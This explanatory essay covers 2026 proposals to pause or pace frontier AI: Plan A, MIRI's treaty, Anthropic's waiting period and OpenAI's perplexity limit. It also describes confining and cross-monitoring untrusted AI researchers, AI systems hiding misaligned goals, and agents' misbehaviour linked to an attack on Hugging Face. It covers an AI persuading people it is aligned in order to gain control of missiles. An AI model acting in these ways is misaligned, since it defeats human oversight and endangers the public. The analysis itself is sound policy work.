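The pause in the mid-2030s is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment with the help of AI systems as capable as the best human experts. These systems may not be trustworthy, so people would confine them. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did, and people would keep testing the defences. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

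Confining an AI system might stop it from escaping without making its research honest. Kokotajlo's main worry is that a capable system might know its goals are wrong and hide this until hiding it no longer matters. He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion AI systems thinking 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years if they weren't deceptive. If they were deceptive, having so many of them would make things worse.

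In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI 2040*, one co-author conceded that giving AI systems enough philosophical competence may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* examines the level at which people would start to hand safety research over to AI systems, and calls the reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy".

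Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040. It rejects a permanent halt, however, on the expectation that treaties would collapse and secret projects would catch up. A long pause under Plan A would face the same dangers, and the world would have far more computing power by then. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but overall he expects they won't solve it in time.

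### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose the resulting goals or even tell what they are. They believe a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly pursue goals other than human survival and be able to achieve them.

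That November, their institute, MIRI, turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model and bans research that would make AI more dangerous. People could keep using existing systems. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, MIRI wants to stop all work that advances general AI capabilities, possibly for decades.

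Plan A and the MIRI treaty both begin with a pause and need much the same inspectors and chip records, but their supporters disagree about what should happen next. *A short summary of AI 2040* says a halt is better if the deal will last and more capable AI systems wouldn't help much with safety, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and such systems would be useful and safe. Its preferred form of halt would last several years while people work out how to resume. The two governments could therefore agree on the first stage without settling the argument.

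A longer halt would be harder to enforce. As algorithms improve, a secret project needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to look for smaller computers. MIRI's ban on dangerous research is meant to slow this down, but inspectors would find ideas harder to track than chips. A halt does avoid one problem with Plan A. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that the governments and companies running any plan for advanced AI could change it slightly to keep the power for themselves, and that only stopping would prevent this.

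### Planning around a miracle

In a 2021 written discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why he thought most hopeful plans were worthless. He agreed that another surprising revolution might well come before AGI, but said that expecting a particular revolution with particular benefits was "conjuring expected good from nowhere", like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He did want people to be ready to use unexpected good luck, which he called a miracle. He put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to use one.

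Ngo answered that surprises should also weaken confidence in predictions of doom. Yudkowsky had written years earlier about self-improving AI, but had not foreseen how far training neural networks with enormous computing power would go. Ngo argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to the subject, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He said Yudkowsky's argument for extinction similarly depended on an unstated premise that nothing else would make his theory less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument needed this premise, but said his earlier warnings about unknown miracles already covered it.

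Both points can be right. Suppose a theory implies a 95% chance of extinction but has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 70% (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1). Ngo's doubt lowers the estimated risk by about a quarter, but it doesn't provide a way to reduce the rest. A developer who relied on the theory being wrong would still be making the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

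Yudkowsky's rule is also a problem for his own side. When Ngo raised the idea of the United States and China cooperating deeply before AI had caused any disasters, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that had never happened. He was sceptical of any political event that would have to go better than all earlier ones. MIRI's treaty now depends on such cooperation, as does Plan A. Supporters of both can say which agreement they want and how inspectors would check it, so they aren't waiting for an unspecified miracle, but they still need an unusually good political result.

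### What the companies have written down

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. One of the six categories, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, along with its research and internal monitoring. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies got higher than a D in this category, although Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall. After the previous edition, Google DeepMind said its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

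The institute isn't a neutral examiner, but a company could answer the charge by publishing a convincing strategy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, is one of the most detailed attempts. It divides the danger into misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many people and organisations interact, and it concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it proposes identifying dangerous abilities early and restricting who can use them. To address misalignment, it proposes that developers train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge its work, and then monitor it and limit its access in case the training has failed.

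This is a serious research programme, and much of it resembles the controls in Plan A. But it is mainly a set of methods, and because it leaves structural risks aside, it doesn't explain what Google DeepMind would do if the methods weren't ready and a competitor was about to go ahead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in November 2026 that there is no plan. Alexander had similarly complained in July that people couldn't even picture what success with AI would look like. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's claim is wrong, since Google DeepMind has a written approach and OpenAI and Anthropic have frameworks with thresholds. It is much stronger if it means that no company has explained how its methods, its competitors and governments would together produce a safe result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently the companies had basically said they would follow Plan D. He was encouraged when more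 than 1,000 of their employees asked for ways to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic called the request reasonable.

### Handing control to AI systems

In late 2026 people also argued over whether the companies' real strategy was to hand control to their AI systems. OpenAI hopes that AI will help solve alignment, and AI systems already write much of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo had told Lawfare that the danger was a chain of trust. If Claude ran Anthropic and built the next Claude, which built the one after that, people could trust the last system only if every earlier one had passed on the right goals. He thinks the chain fails at the start because current models are not aligned.

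If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, the chance that ten generations in a row succeed is about 60% (0.95^10). If each generation also halves the next one's chance of failure, the figure rises to about 90%. Much therefore depends on whether better AI makes the next system easier or harder to check.

Amodei replies in his November essays that the risk depends on what developers do. On this view, a company can have AI systems do a great deal of research while people still decide what to train and release. This differs from handing over control, but only as long as people understand the work well enough to reject it.

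Plan A also ends in a handover to AI. Around 2040, elected and party leaders would still run ordinary policy, but AI systems would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. Alexander argues that once AI systems are aligned, the remaining danger comes from people. The handover would follow years of public research monitored by rival governments, so it would get far more scrutiny than any company's internal decisions get now. But people would need to be very certain that the systems were aligned, and an AI system seeking control of the missiles would have a strong incentive to convince them that it was.

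## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Plan A can't begin until the United States and China agree on how fast AI should advance. In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed smaller steps that could start sooner. Both wanted pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. They disagreed about who should set the pace and how to measure it.

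### Two plans from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. No leading company announced a pause.

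A few months later, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only once they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run this: public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor for all of them, or a law.

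Like Anthropic's policy of the same year, the scheme relies on tests instead of a forecast of dates. Its advantage over that policy is that a developer doesn't fall behind its rivals for reporting a danger. But the rivals lose time because of someone else's model, so they have a reason to dispute the test.

### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by industry employees in July 2026, called for industry and governments to have the option of slowing development, but didn't ask them to use it yet. It gave two reasons why that option didn't exist. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical means or the institutions to slow everyone at once. The missing tools might include a way to inspect a rival's data centre or a procedure for agreeing on a common limit.

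Asking for tools also allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about when to use them. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

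The request also depends on a forecast, because tools are useful only if they are ready in time. The signatories thought companies might be close to automating AI research.

### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei's views changed a great deal during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted to begin with limited laws, mainly requiring companies to disclose risks, and to add stronger rules when evidence justified them. By June he wanted the government to test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought even stricter regulation might follow. In September he asked the industry to slow down.

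Amodei gave two reasons for the September change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed him. He worried that within six to 12 months, or by some point between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

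He still thinks the 2023 letter came too early, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, and asks what people would have done with the extra months. The letter proposed using them to develop shared safety rules with outside audits. People could also have started work in 2023 on many of the tools that employees found missing in 2026, because learning to inspect a data centre doesn't require a capable model to study.

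On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law. The table draws on Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
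| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | Companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further |

In January Amodei wanted lawmakers to wait for evidence of danger before adding restrictions, but by November he wanted developers to produce evidence of safety before continuing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

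### Fourteen days or ninety

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a new Claude could start work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and lets an agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

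Olle Häggström, who had also objected to Bostrom's calculations, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 360 to 540 days.

He points out that even this is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits, when a company could keep using its previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. Two weeks with the old model then produce the same progress as 11.2 days with the new one, so a two-week wait delays progress by only 2.8 days. The table compares the two cases over six generations.

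| Wait after each model | Delay if research stops | Delay if the old model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days |

In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed law would provide about that much time only if research stopped during each wait. Anthropic's own rule would provide far less, whether or not research stopped.

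The wait matters more when each new model is a big improvement. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a company that kept using the old one would do half as much research during the wait. The rule also limits how often the newest model can help build the next. Even if AI systems could design and train their successors instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The longer version would therefore seriously slow recursive self-improvement that runs without people. It would have much less effect on a company that releases models every few months and still needs human researchers to develop them.

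Setting the length of the wait also means predicting how quickly people can find problems in a new model. OpenAI took almost ten weeks from the first sign of its agents' misbehaviour to connect the agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors would probably miss a similar problem during a 14-day wait but might catch it within 90 days.

Someone must also decide which models are capable enough to count and which research is about safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which of its research is about safety. The distinction is blurred, since some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is both safety and capabilities research.

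### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's other main step was to delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work, who found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

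Other work continued. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, two weeks after it had told prospective investors about the delay. A company can also improve its models for a long time without better pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using OpenAI's figures, that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step, and a company can continue both during a six-week gap in pretraining.

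Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. The delay is therefore a serious competitive setback for Anthropic, but that doesn't establish how much safer it makes anyone.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It would limit how much smarter than people AI may become at any given time, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast AI improves. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human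 abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, these should concern whether people can still monitor what a model does.

To measure capability, they would use perplexity alongside other tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it on 22 November. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

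−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The scores and abilities below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities are calculated from the scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
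|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to appear as prediction improves, so companies should agree not to pass a certain prediction score until they can monitor models better, for instance with a replacement for today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who says that capping this score has an advantage over limiting computing power. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips would not restrict.

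Mint's *Explained* lists four drawbacks that Pachocki concedes. The first is that companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens. If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 800 tokens and scores 1.0, they have predicted the passage equally well, because both totals are 800. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens.

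Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 might therefore take effect long before a dangerous ability appears or just after it does.

A third drawback is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone, set at GPT-4's level in 2023, would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made over the next three years, up to GPT-5.2.

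Some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. Equal steps on the scale may therefore be very different in practice, and the late ones could be the most important.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data. He still thinks publishing the figures was useful. He also complains that Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one.

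### Why each company waits for the others

Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has promised only 14 on its own. The invented scores below show why a company might want the law to require more than it will do alone. Each company either paces or races, and company A's score is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

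Companies A and B each score one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. A law can change this by fining companies that race. The fine must be worth more than one point if inspectors catch every violation, and more than two if they catch only half.

These scores assume that a company gains by racing alone. A company that fears its own AI could kill everyone might think racing alone is as bad as both companies racing, which would change each 4 in the table to a 2. Pacing is then the better choice if the other company is more than 50% likely to pace too. OpenAI and Anthropic both talk as though they were in this position, and OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards.

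That confidence is harder to have as the number of companies grows. If one racing company is enough to spoil the result, and each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of pacing, the chance that all four will pace is only 41% (0.8⁴). Google, for one, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei hopes that competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies often then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks that setting a good example does not justify leading a race to superintelligence if the example falls far short of what is necessary.

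Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. He supports a strategy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Scott Alexander has argued against. If a company stopped and nobody followed, it would delay the most dangerous systems by roughly the length of its lead, a few months at most. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on whether it would persuade governments or other companies to act. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, but for weeks at a time, which doesn't show how rivals would respond to a company that stopped for good.

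### Checking who has slowed down

Outsiders can see a new product but not a training run that hasn't started. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. It still argues that Anthropic did move something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. That risk is a useful check, but only on companies that sell shares to the public.

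A waiting period is even harder to observe. An inspector would need records of which model worked on which project, and enough knowledge of the research to tell safety work from capabilities work. Embedded evaluators could do this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October.

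OpenAI's proposal is less specific about how its limits would be checked. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names nobody to verify the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them. Outsiders also can't reproduce the company's perplexity scores, because they come from its internal code.

### China and competition law

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the usual objection to slowing down, that China would catch up. It argues that this is less likely than people think because Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. They are about seven months behind. Without American models to copy and methods to learn from, they would be about 13 or 14 months behind, since American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power. If American companies held back new models for six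 months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to copy and learn from, so the gap might not change much.

The argument is weaker if American companies slow their research as well as their releases. ChinaTalk expects slower research to reduce the American lead without eliminating it, and concludes that the United States could regulate alone. Its estimates rest on little evidence about how much copying helps. Chinese companies are also closest to American ones in agentic coding, where AI works through long programming tasks by itself, the ability that matters most for automating AI research. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development while American companies take more care.

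Companies that try to slow down together also risk breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A promise not to train more capable models could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett raised this problem in 2023, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. This problem is bigger for OpenAI's plan, which relies on an agreement between companies, than for Amodei's, because companies don't have to agree with each other if a law sets the same waiting period for all of them.

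### Who would run the rules

Some critics think Amodei's plan gives too much power to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that the biggest companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow.

Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, alleges that the outside auditors would come from a circle with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A regulator should take such ties seriously and license evaluators who don't have them. But METR's November report is some evidence that its staff don't simply do what Anthropic wants, since it found that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

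Commercial interest is also a reasonable cause for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. The shares rose on the morning the essay appeared, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

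A company that is ahead may well want to protect its lead. The waiting period would do this badly because it applies only to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would slow the leader first and help others catch up. The complaint that the proposals protect leaders fits the other principles better, since risk assessments and embedded evaluators burden a rich company less than a new one, unless the law exempts developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

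### Washington, London and Beijing

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation on AI had largely stalled by the end of November. President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, and most Republicans in Congress followed him. In September he had instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies, who promised to develop common safety standards.

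The British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. That month, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The agreement gives the two governments a way to discuss pacing but doesn't commit either to slowing down.

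Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying "Laws are better" than blog posts. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of an AI law, but Trump could veto it. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model that month.
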